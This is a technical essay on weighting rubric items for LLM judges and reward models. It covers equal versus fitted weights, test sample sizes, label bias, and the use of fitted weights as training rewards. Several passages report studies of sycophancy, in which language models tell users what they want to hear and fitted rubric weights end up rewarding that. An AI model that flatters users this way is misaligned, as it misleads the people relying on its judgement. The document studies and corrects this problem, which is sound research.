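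$$\frac{1}{0.5}\int_{0.25}^{0.75} (\beta - 0.5)^2 \, d\beta = \frac{1}{48}$$

The conclusion still holds after the correction. The true weights explain 13/48 of the variance per predictor on average, and equal weights lose 1/13 of that explained variance, or about 8%. The formula for $\rho$ gives the same result, since $c^2$ is 1/12 here and so $\rho^2$ is 12/13.

Wainer's claim that the theorem holds for any interval of the same width is more misleading. If the true weights lie between 0 and 0.5, equal weights still lose 1/48 of the variance per predictor, but the predictors explain much less, so the loss is a quarter of the explained variance. The theorem also can't apply to long rubrics with uncorrelated items, because four uncorrelated predictors with weights between 0.25 and 0.75 would on average explain 108% of the variance.

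### When equal weights fail

Giving an item the wrong sign is the most damaging weighting error. If a rubric has ten uncorrelated items that matter equally and one has the wrong sign, its total correlates 0.8 with the correct total. With two wrong signs, the correlation falls to 0.6. The right sign isn't always obvious, and it can depend on the target, as it did for surgeons' remarks that invited reflection. Wainer recommends dropping any predictor whose sign is unknown.

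Preference labels can help decide which rubric items to include even if they are too few to fit weights. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract rubric items from preference labels, then kept an item only if the preferred answer scored higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs to which it applied. An item about length, for example, may apply to many pairs but would be dropped if the longer answer won only about half the time. Without setting any weights, this selection raised the accuracy of LLM judges using the rubrics from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges and two prompt templates.

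Equal weights are also dangerous when a rare item should be decisive. Suppose a rubric has nine independent merits, each worth 1 point and met by half the answers, and 1% of answers contain a dangerous dose, for which the rubric should deduct 5 points. If it deducts only 1 point, its total still correlates 0.97 with the correct total, even though a single merit is then enough to offset the dangerous dose.

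Finally, fitted weights win once there are enough labels, unless the true weights really are equal. Let $R^2$ be the share of the target's variance that the best possible weights explain. Equal weights lose $(1-\rho^2)R^2$ of the variance however large the sample is, while regression on $n$ ratings loses about $(1-R^2)K/n$ through sampling error. The losses are the same when

$$\frac{n}{K} = \frac{1-R^2}{(1-\rho^2)\,R^2}$$

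With ten items, a $c$ of 0.5 and an $R^2$ of 0.3, this is 12 ratings per item if the items are uncorrelated and 52 if they correlate at 0.3. Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 is between these figures, but correlated items can require far more. Less noisy ratings raise $R^2$ and so reduce the number of ratings needed.

Einhorn and Hogarth accepted unequal weights when a large sample showed that the true weights differ. Wainer disagreed, because a difference can be statistically certain and still hardly affect the predictions. Developers can avoid choosing between equal and fitted weights by shrinking the fitted weights towards equal ones, a method that relies more on the data as the sample grows. Laughlin proposed another way to avoid the choice in *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression*.

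### Weights fitted to preferences in online retail

The best test of fitted rubric weights so far is EcomWriteBench, for which people who work in retail compared answers to e-commerce writing tasks. Liang and colleagues started with a single set of weights for all tasks, adapted it to each of 13 categories, and then adapted each category's weights to its tasks. If $d_p$ contains the differences in item scores between the preferred and the rejected answer in pair $p$, the three fits are

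$$w^{\text{all}} = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \sum_{\text{all } p} \big[1 - w \cdot d_p\big]_+^2$$

$$w^{\text{cat}} = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \sum_{p \text{ in category}} \big[1 - w \cdot d_p\big]_+^2 + \lambda \,\lVert w - w^{\text{all}} \rVert^2$$

$$w^{\text{task}} = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \sum_{p \text{ in task}} \big[1 - w \cdot d_p\big]_+^2 + \mu \,\lVert w - w^{\text{cat}} \rVert^2$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ determine how strongly each level pulls on the next. Liang and colleagues tried 64 combinations of the two and got the best agreement with a $\lambda$ of 0 and a $\mu$ of 0.03. The category weights were therefore independent of the overall ones, and the task weights were pulled only weakly towards their category's.

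The table shows how often each rule gave the preferred answer the higher score. The two columns for familiar tasks use new prompts from tasks that also supplied training data. For unfamiliar tasks, Liang and colleagues left one whole task out of the training data at a time.

| Rule | Familiar tasks, unanimous labels | Familiar tasks, majority labels | Unfamiliar tasks, unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|
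| LLM judges' overall scores | 78.5% | 69.2% | n/a |
| Equal weights | 82.5% | 72.7% | 82.6% |
| One set of weights for all tasks | 85.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| Category weights | 87.1% | 76.3% | 84.8% |
| Task weights | 89.0% | 77.3% | n/a |

The 6.4-point gain from task weights is larger than the usual claims for equal weights would suggest. The weights evidently differ a great deal between tasks. For example, format items get the most weight in food delivery recommendations, while items about content and the user's intent get the most in customer service. Liang and colleagues also gave the same item scores to neural networks, boosted trees and other flexible rules, the best of which reached 86.9%. Those rules didn't share information between levels in the same way, though, so the sharing may explain some of the difference.

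The 89.0% figure is for easy cases, because Liang and colleagues fitted and tested the weights only on the 18,780 pairs where all annotators agreed, out of 39,321 with a majority preference. When they applied the same weights to every pair with a majority, the gain over equal weights fell to 4.6 points. By subtraction, agreement on the pairs without a complete, unanimous set of labels was about 64% with equal weights and 67% with task weights, a gain of about 3 points. Unanimous labels also contain less noise, which makes the weights easier to estimate.

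Liang and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ and $\mu$ on the same held-out data they used to report results, but this can't explain much of the gain, since fits without any sharing did only 0.4 points worse. Breaking ties may explain more of it, because a tie counts as an error and averages of whole-number scores tie more often with equal weights than with fitted ones.

The result for unfamiliar tasks is the most useful for a developer with a new task, because a single set of weights fitted to the other tasks gained 2.05 points over equal weights (95% interval 1.16 to 2.95) with no shrinkage setting to tune. Category weights added another 0.19 points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit of fitting therefore requires labels from the task itself.

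Averaging the scores of several judges helped about as much as fitting the weights, and it needs no preference labels. With equal weights, Liang and colleagues got 82.5% agreement from the average of three LLM judges and 75.5% from the best single judge. Averages tie less often than single judges' scores, so this comparison also overstates the improvement.

### Weights from a language model's opinion of importance

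Yang and colleagues obtained weights without preference labels by having GPT-4.1 choose the more important item in each pair. Each choice sets a target ratio, such as 2 to 1, between the two weights. These targets usually conflict. If the model ranks three items in the order A, B, C, the targets for A and B and for B and C together make A four times as heavy as C, but the target for A and C makes it only twice as heavy. The matrix calculation finds a compromise, in this case weights of 49%, 31% and 20%. If the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the three weights are equal. When the choices conflict too much, Yang and colleagues show the model its earlier answers and reasons and have it judge every pair again.

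The table shows the share of preference labels that each set of weights predicted. The "Overlap only" column uses another method that Yang and colleagues tested, which gives less weight to items whose scores are correlated and ignores the items' importance.

| Benchmark | Equal | All weights in one request | Overlap only | Pairs of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
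| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Comparing pairs of items gained 2.6 points over equal weights on average. Correcting for overlap alone gained 1.7 points, nearly two thirds as much, without asking anyone which items matter. This fits the older argument for regression, which also corrects for overlap.

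Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some of the tests are small. On ResearchQA, the reported accuracies all differ by multiples of about 0.3 points, which implies at most about 340 pairs. The 2.9-point gain on that benchmark would then amount to ten pairs or fewer.

The same method also gained less when four other language models scored the items, with an average improvement of 1.8 points. It beat equal weights in 23 of those 24 comparisons, but on RubricBench the gain fell from 2.4 points to between 0.4 and 1.3. The choice of judge mattered much more than the weights. On JudgeBench, agreement under equal weights ranged from 58.9% to 80.2% depending on which model scored the items.

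Yang and colleagues then trained three small language models with the weighted scores as the reward. Each cell gives the result before training, after training with equal weights, and after training with weights from pairs of items. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for length, the Arena-Hard figures are win rates adjusted for style, and the BiGGen Bench scores are out of 100.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | BiGGen Bench |
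|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 / 19.1 / 23.5 | 27.6 / 28.6 / 31.5 | 59.2 / 61.5 / 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 / 33.8 / 37.7 | 53.4 / 56.9 / 58.1 | 69.0 / 71.8 / 73.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 / 43.7 / 46.4 | 72.3 / 74.2 / 75.2 | 76.8 / 77.7 / 79.8 |

The importance weights did better than equal weights in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.5 points. However, GPT-4.1 both set these weights and judged the trained models' answers, so some of the gain may come from training the models to match GPT-4.1's preferences. This can't easily explain why the overlap weights, which don't depend on those preferences, also did better than equal weights in eight of the nine comparisons.

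Neither of these studies tested expert weights. EcomWriteBench has no expert weights, and Yang and colleagues removed any weights that came with the rubrics so that every method would start from the same items. Fan and colleagues used the official weights to define the correct ranking. Yao and colleagues compared their fitted weights only with a language model's. So it is still unknown whether fitted weights usually beat a careful expert's.

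### Designing a fair comparison

A developer can compare fitted, expert and equal weights for their own rubric on labels not used in the fitting. All three sets of weights should use the same items and item scores, and give each item the same sign. The developer should choose the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation within the training data and use the test data only once. A tie should earn half credit under every set of weights, so that none can gain from breaking ties at random.

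What the test shows depends on what the developer holds out.

| Held out | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| All pairs from some prompts | Whether the weights work on new prompts for the same tasks |
| All pairs from some tasks | Whether they work on a task without labels |
| All labels from some annotators | Whether they describe more than the tastes of the people who supplied the training labels |
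| The newest answers and labels | Whether they still work after models and users have changed |

Splitting the data by prompt is the minimum, because a random split of pairs, such as the one Yao and colleagues used, makes the test too easy. Liang and colleagues split by prompt and by task. They couldn't have split by annotator, because their data doesn't show who made each label. An anonymous annotator identifier and a date are therefore worth storing with every label from the start.

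Resampling shows how much the weights depend on which prompts happened to be in the data. The developer draws prompts at random with replacement, refits the weights and repeats this a few hundred times. When Liang and colleagues did this 300 times, format items had the largest share of the weight in food delivery recommendations in 98% of the fits. For user reviews, style items had the largest share in only 51% of the fits, and the interval for their share ran from 0 to 0.73, so the weights for user reviews are mostly noise as a measure of what customers care about.

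Two quite different sets of weights can give nearly the same totals, so unstable weights don't always make bad predictions. The developer should also check how often refitting changes which answer scores highest. If the top answer stays the same while the weights vary, the rubric is safe to use for ranking similar answers, but nobody should draw conclusions from the individual weights.

The next check is to change the judge. Liang and colleagues fitted new weights for each of their three judges, and task weights beat equal weights by 6 to 9 points every time. This shows that the fitting method works with different judges. To find out whether the weights themselves transfer, the developer has to keep them fixed and have another judge score the items. If the fitted weights then do worse than expert weights, they were probably correcting the original judge's errors. Similar results with two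 judges don't guarantee a good rubric, because judges can agree on a flawed interpretation of an item, as Roy and colleagues point out.

#### How many pairs the test needs

Only pairs on which two rules disagree help to show which is better, because on all the others they are both right or both wrong. If the rules disagree on a share $d$ of pairs and the true difference in agreement is $g$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level requires about

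$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \, d}{g^2}$$

labelled pairs. The constant is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$.

| Pairs on which the rules disagree | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,500 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 15% | 11,800 | 2,900 | 1,300 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 2,600 |

Suppose fitted and expert weights disagree on 15% of pairs, with the fitted weights right on 9% of all pairs and the expert weights right on the other 6%. Detecting this difference of 3 points takes about 1,300 pairs. If several pairs come from each prompt, detecting it takes more pairs, because results from the same prompt tend to be similar. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the number rises to about 2,500.

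At three minutes per label, 1,300 pairs would take a doctor 65 hours, most of it spent on pairs on which the two rules agree. The developer can save most of this time by having the LLM judge score a few thousand unlabelled pairs, calculating both totals, and asking the doctor only about the pairs on which the rules disagree. About 200 labels, or 10 hours of work, are then enough to tell a 60% share of wins from 50%. The difference in agreement over all pairs is the gap between the two rules' shares of wins multiplied by the share of pairs on which they disagree. In this example, the gap is 20 points (60% against 40%) and the rules disagree on 15% of pairs, so the difference is 3 points.

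## When the labels are biased

If the doctor who judges the disputed pairs consistently prefers something that doesn't help patients, the test will favour the weights that reproduce her preference. This is label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded target and what the developer cares about. Collecting more labels reduces random error but does not reduce label bias.

### How a better fit can make a rubric worse

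Suppose a rubric has two items, accuracy ($A$) and agreement with the user's opinion ($S$). Their scores are independent and each has a variance of 1. Accuracy is what makes an answer valuable, and agreeing for its own sake does slight harm, so the true value of an answer is

$$T = A - 0.2\,S$$

The judges, however, like to see the user's opinion confirmed. Their ratings follow

$$L = 0.6\,A + 0.5\,S$$

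A regression of the ratings on the item scores returns weights of exactly 0.6 and 0.5, and the resulting rule predicts every rating perfectly. Its correlation with the true value is

$$\rho = \frac{0.6 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.5^2}\;\sqrt{1^2 + 0.2^2}} = 0.63$$

The table compares this rule with one that ignores agreement altogether. The shares of pairs assume that the scores are normally distributed.

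| Rule | Correlation with labels | Pairs ordered as the judges would | Correlation with true value | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 1.00 | 100% | 0.63 | 72% |
| Accuracy alone | 0.77 | 78% | 0.98 | 94% |

Adding the agreement item gains 22 percentage points of agreement with the judges and loses 22 points of agreement with the truth.

Agreement with held-out labels can't reveal the bias, because those labels come from the same annotators. Cross-validation would choose the fitted weights every time. Holding out some annotators would help only if the bias differed between them, and here they all share it.

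### Medical costs as a measure of need

Outcomes can be biased too. In a well-known case, an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited the algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm understated Black patients' needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites.

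*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so checking its accuracy separately for each group would have revealed nothing wrong. The bias appears only in a comparison of patients with the same medical need. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the audit covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, but nothing about the mechanism is specific to that hospital.

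Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when an extra feature does this kind of harm. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $Z$ the feature in question and $X$ all the other features. If the prediction is linear in $Z$, leaving $Z$ out gives an equal or smaller squared error on the true outcome whenever

$$\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) = -\,\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)$$

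A feature should be left out if, among cases that are otherwise alike, it rises with the proxy but falls as the true outcome rises, or the reverse. Agreement meets this condition in the two-item example. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, extra features help or at least do no harm, so the usual advice holds.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, dropping agreement would improve the ranking as long as its true weight was less than 0.36 times that of accuracy. So including an item can make the ranking worse even if its true weight is positive, when the labels exaggerate its importance enough.

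A feature can also meet the condition without any direct connection to bad behaviour. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where offences are more likely to end in arrest. That person has probably committed fewer offences than the other, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model fitted to arrests will therefore rate that person as more dangerous, although the evidence suggests they are less dangerous.

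Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, a synthetic copy that protects patients' privacy. They fitted two models to predict future costs, one with all 150 predictors and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographics. The smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases a year later, at every programme size, and it enrolled more Black patients. Both models still predicted costs, which were the wrong target, so the improvement came only from the choice of features.

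### Agreement with the user in preference labels

The agreement item in the example is plausible. Models often give users the answers they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, and preference labels may be one cause. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using what was in effect a fitted rubric. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a collection of preference labels published by Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matches the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the labels from these comparisons, with the weights shrunk strongly towards zero.

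The fitted rule predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. By the standards of the previous section, the rubric was a success. But matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The preference for agreement was modest, since no feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

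Some of this bias may come from ignorance rather than a taste for flattery. For 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers two answers written by a language model, one that corrected the misconception and one that argued persuasively for it. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no opinion of their own to see confirmed, and they couldn't look anything up. Using judges who know the subject would fix this kind of error, but not necessarily a liking for agreeable answers.

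Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that agreeing with a user is often right. They had a language model rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 items. The table covers hh-rlhf and two other collections. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

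| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

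When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't generally prefer flattery, and that the bias depends on the kind of claim and on who supplies the labels. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, these comparisons don't control for other qualities, so the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

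These results suggest that broad rubric items are risky. Suppose an item measures only whether the answer agrees with the user. If most users in the collection are right, the item will get a positive weight because agreeing is usually correct, but the rubric will then also reward agreement with users who are wrong. Splitting the item into "confirms a correct claim" and "confirms a false or unsupported claim" would separate these cases. With labels like those in Chatbot Arena, though, the second item could still get a positive weight on moral questions.

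### Weights for items from Anthropic's constitution

Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights of a much larger rubric and found that one version rewarded sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.7 turned Anthropic's constitution into 329 items, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful. Over several rounds, the researchers split items that combined different behaviours, such as excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback, so that a higher score always means more of one behaviour.

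Scores on most of the 329 items rarely varied in the four experimental tasks, which covered political questions, harmful requests, feedback on users' work and job recommendations. Gaebler and colleagues therefore kept only 89 items. They kept an item if, in at least one task, its scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that 10% of answers meet. They also kept every item whose weight they planned to change.

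Sycophancy is hard to score from one answer, because praise may be deserved. The judge therefore asked the model the same question again without the signs of what the user wanted to hear, and compared the two answers. If the model gave a poem 4 out of 5 when it knew the user liked it and 3 when it didn't, its answer had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. A separate item recorded performative independence, meaning movement away from what the user wanted to hear.

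Gaebler and colleagues did this separately for three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored the items and ranked the answers, with the whole constitution in its instructions. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy doesn't prove that Gemma favors sycophantic responses, because the fit had only about 36 choices per weight, many of the 89 items overlap, and Gemma's mistakes affect both the scores and the rankings. But a developer who used the fitted weights unchanged would have rewarded sycophancy. Checking the sign of the weight was enough to find this problem.

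To correct the incentive, they subtracted a penalty from the fitted score:

$$r' = r_0 - \beta\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{sycophancy}} + g_{\text{independence}})$$

Here $r_0$ is the fitted score, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across the candidate answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The two $g$ terms are the item scores. Penalising both directions keeps the model from raising its score by contradicting the user. For each of 1,000 pieces of work, they picked the candidate answer with the highest corrected score and fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers.

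They then measured how much higher each model rated the same text when the user claimed to like it than when they claimed to dislike it. Stronger penalties reduced this difference substantially in all three models. The models had trained on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for arguments. It never disappeared, partly because the judge sometimes gave sycophantic answers low sycophancy scores.

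The penalty worked on Qwen and GPT-OSS too, although their fitted weights didn't reward sycophancy. So the experiment shows that changing a weight changes the trained model, but not how much of Gemma's sycophancy would have come from the bias in its fitted weights.

### Whether a rubric keeps bias out

Some researchers argue that rubrics limit label bias automatically. A neural network that reads the whole text can pick up any pattern in the labels, but a weighted sum of rubric items can reproduce a bias only through those items. If no item records an applicant's gender, a rubric can't give men extra points directly.

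Gaebler and colleagues tested this with job recommendations. A model read a description of a person and chose between two jobs, one done mostly by women and one mostly by men. Only the name and pronouns in the description varied. The researchers then corrupted the preference labels by changing each preference for an unstereotypical job to the stereotypical one with probability $q$, so that at $q = 1$ every label favoured the stereotype. They fitted the rubric and five neural reward models to the corrupted labels and used each to choose training answers.

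As $q$ rose, models trained with the neural rewards recommended stereotypical jobs much more often. They also recommended stereotypical films more often, although film recommendations weren't in the training data. Models trained with the rubric changed little, with or without constraints on the signs of the weights. One rubric item measures whether a model treats people differently by gender, but not which gender benefits, so the fit couldn't directly reward stereotypes.

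However, the comparison also favours the rubric because its corrupted data was diluted. The neural models trained only on 400 corrupted pairs. The rubric fit combined 200 corrupted pairs with the unchanged rankings from the other three tasks, so only about 6% of its roughly 3,200 choices were open to corruption, which must explain some of its stability. A fairer test would fit both kinds of reward to the same mixture of data.

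In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) compared two regressions trained on the same labels. Admissions officers had scored 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and made biased copies by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of $b$ points. They then fitted one regression to black-box text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a document, and the other to 396 measures that the officers considered important. A language model scored the applications on these measures, which included the quality of the essays, the strength of the letters and grades in particular courses.

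The embeddings revealed an applicant's gender almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.6%), and the AUC was still 81.2% after Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and similar cues. When $b$ reached 2.5, the embedding model ranked almost no women in the top fifth. The rubric model gave almost the same score to male and female versions of an application, and the share of women among its top choices stayed stable. As in the two-item example, it fitted the biased labels worse but predicted the truth better, and it selected the applicants with the highest true scores.

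The setting suited the rubric well. The officers had based their scores on largely the same factors as the 396 measures, so the rubric omitted little that mattered. The artificial bias depended only on gender, which the rubric did not include.

#### When a legitimate item carries the bias

The better the items predict gender, the more of such a bias reaches the fitted scores. Suppose the groups are equally large, and let $G$ be 1 for men and −1 for women, so that the biased label is $Y + bG$. Least squares is linear in the target, so the fitted score is the fit to $Y$ plus $b$ times the fit to $G$. The average fit to $G$ differs between men and women by $2R_G^2$, where $R_G^2$ is the share of the variation in gender that the items explain. The bias therefore adds a gap of $2b$ to the labels and a gap of $2bR_G^2$ to the scores. With embeddings that identify gender almost perfectly, nearly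 the whole gap reaches the scores, compared with 9% of it when $R_G^2$ is 0.09.

But a small gap between the groups can hide a badly wrong weight. Isley and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give the example of public service, which women may be more likely to have done. Suppose one standard deviation of public service is really worth 0.5 points, it correlates −0.3 with being male, and it is unrelated to the other items. Its fitted weight is then

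$$w = 0.5 - 0.3\,b$$

With a $b$ of 1, the weight falls to 0.2. With a $b$ of 2.5, it falls to −0.25, so the rubric penalises public service for men as well as women. The item is legitimate and nobody reading the rubric would object to it, but its weight reflects the bias in the labels.

This could happen in chatbot rubrics with items such as "is supportive" or "shows empathy". Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for ones likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic answers, and chose 20, including these two. They turned the values into grading rubrics and trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the resulting rewards. Models trained with rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with matching rubrics that suppressed it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The increase is small, and they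 had looked for the worst cases, but it shows that a rubric can reward sycophancy even when none of its items mention it.

### Correcting a biased weight

The easiest check is to compare each fitted weight's sign with the intended sign. This would have caught Gemma's sycophancy weight, but it would miss public service's weight of 0.2, which has the right sign. Comparing fitted weights with the points experts assigned can suggest that a weight is too large or too small, and so can fitting separate weights to labels from different kinds of judges. If an item's weight is high only when users supply the labels, the developer should ask what users like about it.

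Correcting a biased weight during the fit, rather than afterwards, can shift the bias to a correlated item. Suppose the two-item example had a third item, warm tone, which has no true value and correlates 0.8 with agreement. With all three items in the fit, the regression assigns the bias to agreement and gives warmth a weight of zero. But if the developer leaves agreement out, or constrains its weight to zero or less, the regression reproduces the same bias through warmth's weight.

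| Procedure | Accuracy | Agreement | Warmth | Correlation with true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit without constraints | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Constrain agreement to zero or less | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Fit, then set agreement to 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Fit, then set agreement to −0.12 | 0.6 | −0.12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Overwriting the weight after the fit works much better here, because the agreement item has by then absorbed the bias, and removing the item removes the bias too. A developer who suspects that judges favour some quality, such as length, should therefore include an item for it in the fit, even if the final score won't use that item. This depends on accurate scores, since the warmth item will absorb part of the bias if a judge often misjudges agreement. Gaebler and colleagues got similar results from their constrained and unconstrained fits, so the problem isn't always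 large.

The same method could protect the weight on public service. The developer adds a column for gender, fits the weights and then ignores the column when scoring. There may be legal obstacles to using gender at all. Also, if the rubric lacks an important item on which the groups really differ, the gender column will absorb some real merit along with the bias. Isley and colleagues had a similar problem with a related method, which averaged each application's predicted scores over its male and female versions. Their embedding model, fitted to the original scores, predicted scores 0.67 points higher for the female versions. A model with more information showed almost no such difference, so gender was probably standing in for real merits that the embeddings missed, and averaging over the two versions penalised women.

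None of this shows what the right weight is. The −0.12 in the table comes from the formula for true value, which a developer doesn't have. To find the right weight, a developer needs an outcome that doesn't share the labels' bias.

A small sample of outcomes can be enough, because the task is to choose between two rules, not to estimate every weight. The fitted rule and accuracy alone disagree on 22% of pairs, and accuracy alone matches the true value on all of those. A real outcome would be noisier, but even if it agreed with accuracy alone only 60% of the time, about 200 disputed pairs would probably be enough to show which rule is better. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly suggest that when true outcomes are too expensive to collect for everyone, researchers collect them for a subset and use it to check which features help.

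The outcome used to check for bias in the labels must not share that bias. Whether customers return to a chatbot is a behavior rather than a rating, but customers who enjoy flattery may return for more of it, and the outcome would then favor flattery just as the labels do. For medical advice, a better check is whether the diagnosis in each answer matches later test results. This check covers only part of what makes an answer good, so it is better suited to deciding about one doubtful weight than to fitting the whole rubric.

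Sometimes no suitable outcome exists. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had this problem with crime, because nobody records all offences. They simulated reoffending for 25,918 people arrested for felonies, under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood affects behaviour. Including neighbourhood as a predictor helped under some assumptions and hurt under others. A developer can similarly vary the assumed true weight of a doubtful item and find where the decision changes. In the two-item example, it changes at 0.36 times the weight of accuracy. Experts who cannot agree on an exact weight may well agree that it is below that threshold.

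### Who may overrule a fitted weight

A fitted weight estimates how much a rubric item affects a particular group of judges' choices between answers. Someone can accept that estimate and still overrule the weight because they believe the judges are a poor guide on this item. Who should be allowed to overrule it depends on why the judges are thought to be wrong.

If the judges lacked knowledge, people who have it can overrule them. A cardiologist's expertise is a reason to raise the weight that lay judges' labels give to correct explanations, but it gives no grounds for lowering the weight on plain language. The sycophancy weight in Gaebler and colleagues' study was also easy to challenge, and doing so took no expertise. They had told the model to rank answers by the constitution, which discourages sycophancy, so rewarding it contradicted the instructions.

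Deciding whether to correct the labels is harder when the judges understand what they are choosing and the developer disapproves. Users may know that a chatbot is flattering them and like it anyway. Overruling them is then a decision about what the product should be, which better data won't settle.

The same adjustment can also introduce a bias. Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal arguments by the same amount, and all three models became more conservative, even on topics absent from training. The opposite change made them more liberal. Across the settings, Gemma and Qwen covered at least the full range of political leanings found among the existing models tested. In another experiment, a higher weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful. Gaebler and colleagues say their method doesn't determine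 which priorities a model should have. A company can use it to tilt its model's politics as easily as to remove sycophancy, which is a good reason to publish changes to the weights.

Overruling a learned weight differs from returning to expert weights, even though an expert is replacing a number they dislike. The expert must explain what is wrong with the labels on that item, and the other weights stay as they were.

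In the medical rubric, the experts gave a kind tone half as many points as citing a source, but the doctors' labels gave it twice the weight. If the experts restore both of their original numbers because the new ones look odd, they have gone back to their own opinion. But if they notice that the doctors couldn't open the sources, they have a reason to overrule the weight on sources, because the labels provide little evidence about whether a good source matters. This doesn't justify changing the weight on tone. Someone can test the explanation by letting a few doctors open the sources and seeing whether the weight on sources rises.

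When someone overrules a fitted weight, it helps to record the weight, its interval, the replacement, the reason and who made the decision. The developer should also measure how much the change lowers agreement with the judges on held-out data. A large drop shows how strongly the judges disagree with the person overruling them, but it isn't evidence against the change, since correcting the two-item rubric lowers agreement by 22 points. If the experts find good reasons to overrule most of the weights, the labels are too poor to fit a rubric to, and the developer should spend the money on better labels.

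## Using fitted weights as a training reward

Developers fit and test weights on a fixed set of answers, but in reinforcement learning the answers change while the weights stay fixed. The weights affect what the model learns. Yang, Pan and colleagues got better models with importance weights than with equal weights, and Gaebler and colleagues changed their models' behaviour by altering individual weights. But after a few hundred training steps, the model writes answers unlike those the experts labelled, and nobody has checked the weights on such answers. Training also shifts the answers towards whatever raises the score most easily.

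A reward needs to reflect how much better an answer becomes when the model changes it to meet a rubric item. A fitted weight can be completely different from that improvement, because it describes which answers the experts rated highly among those they saw.

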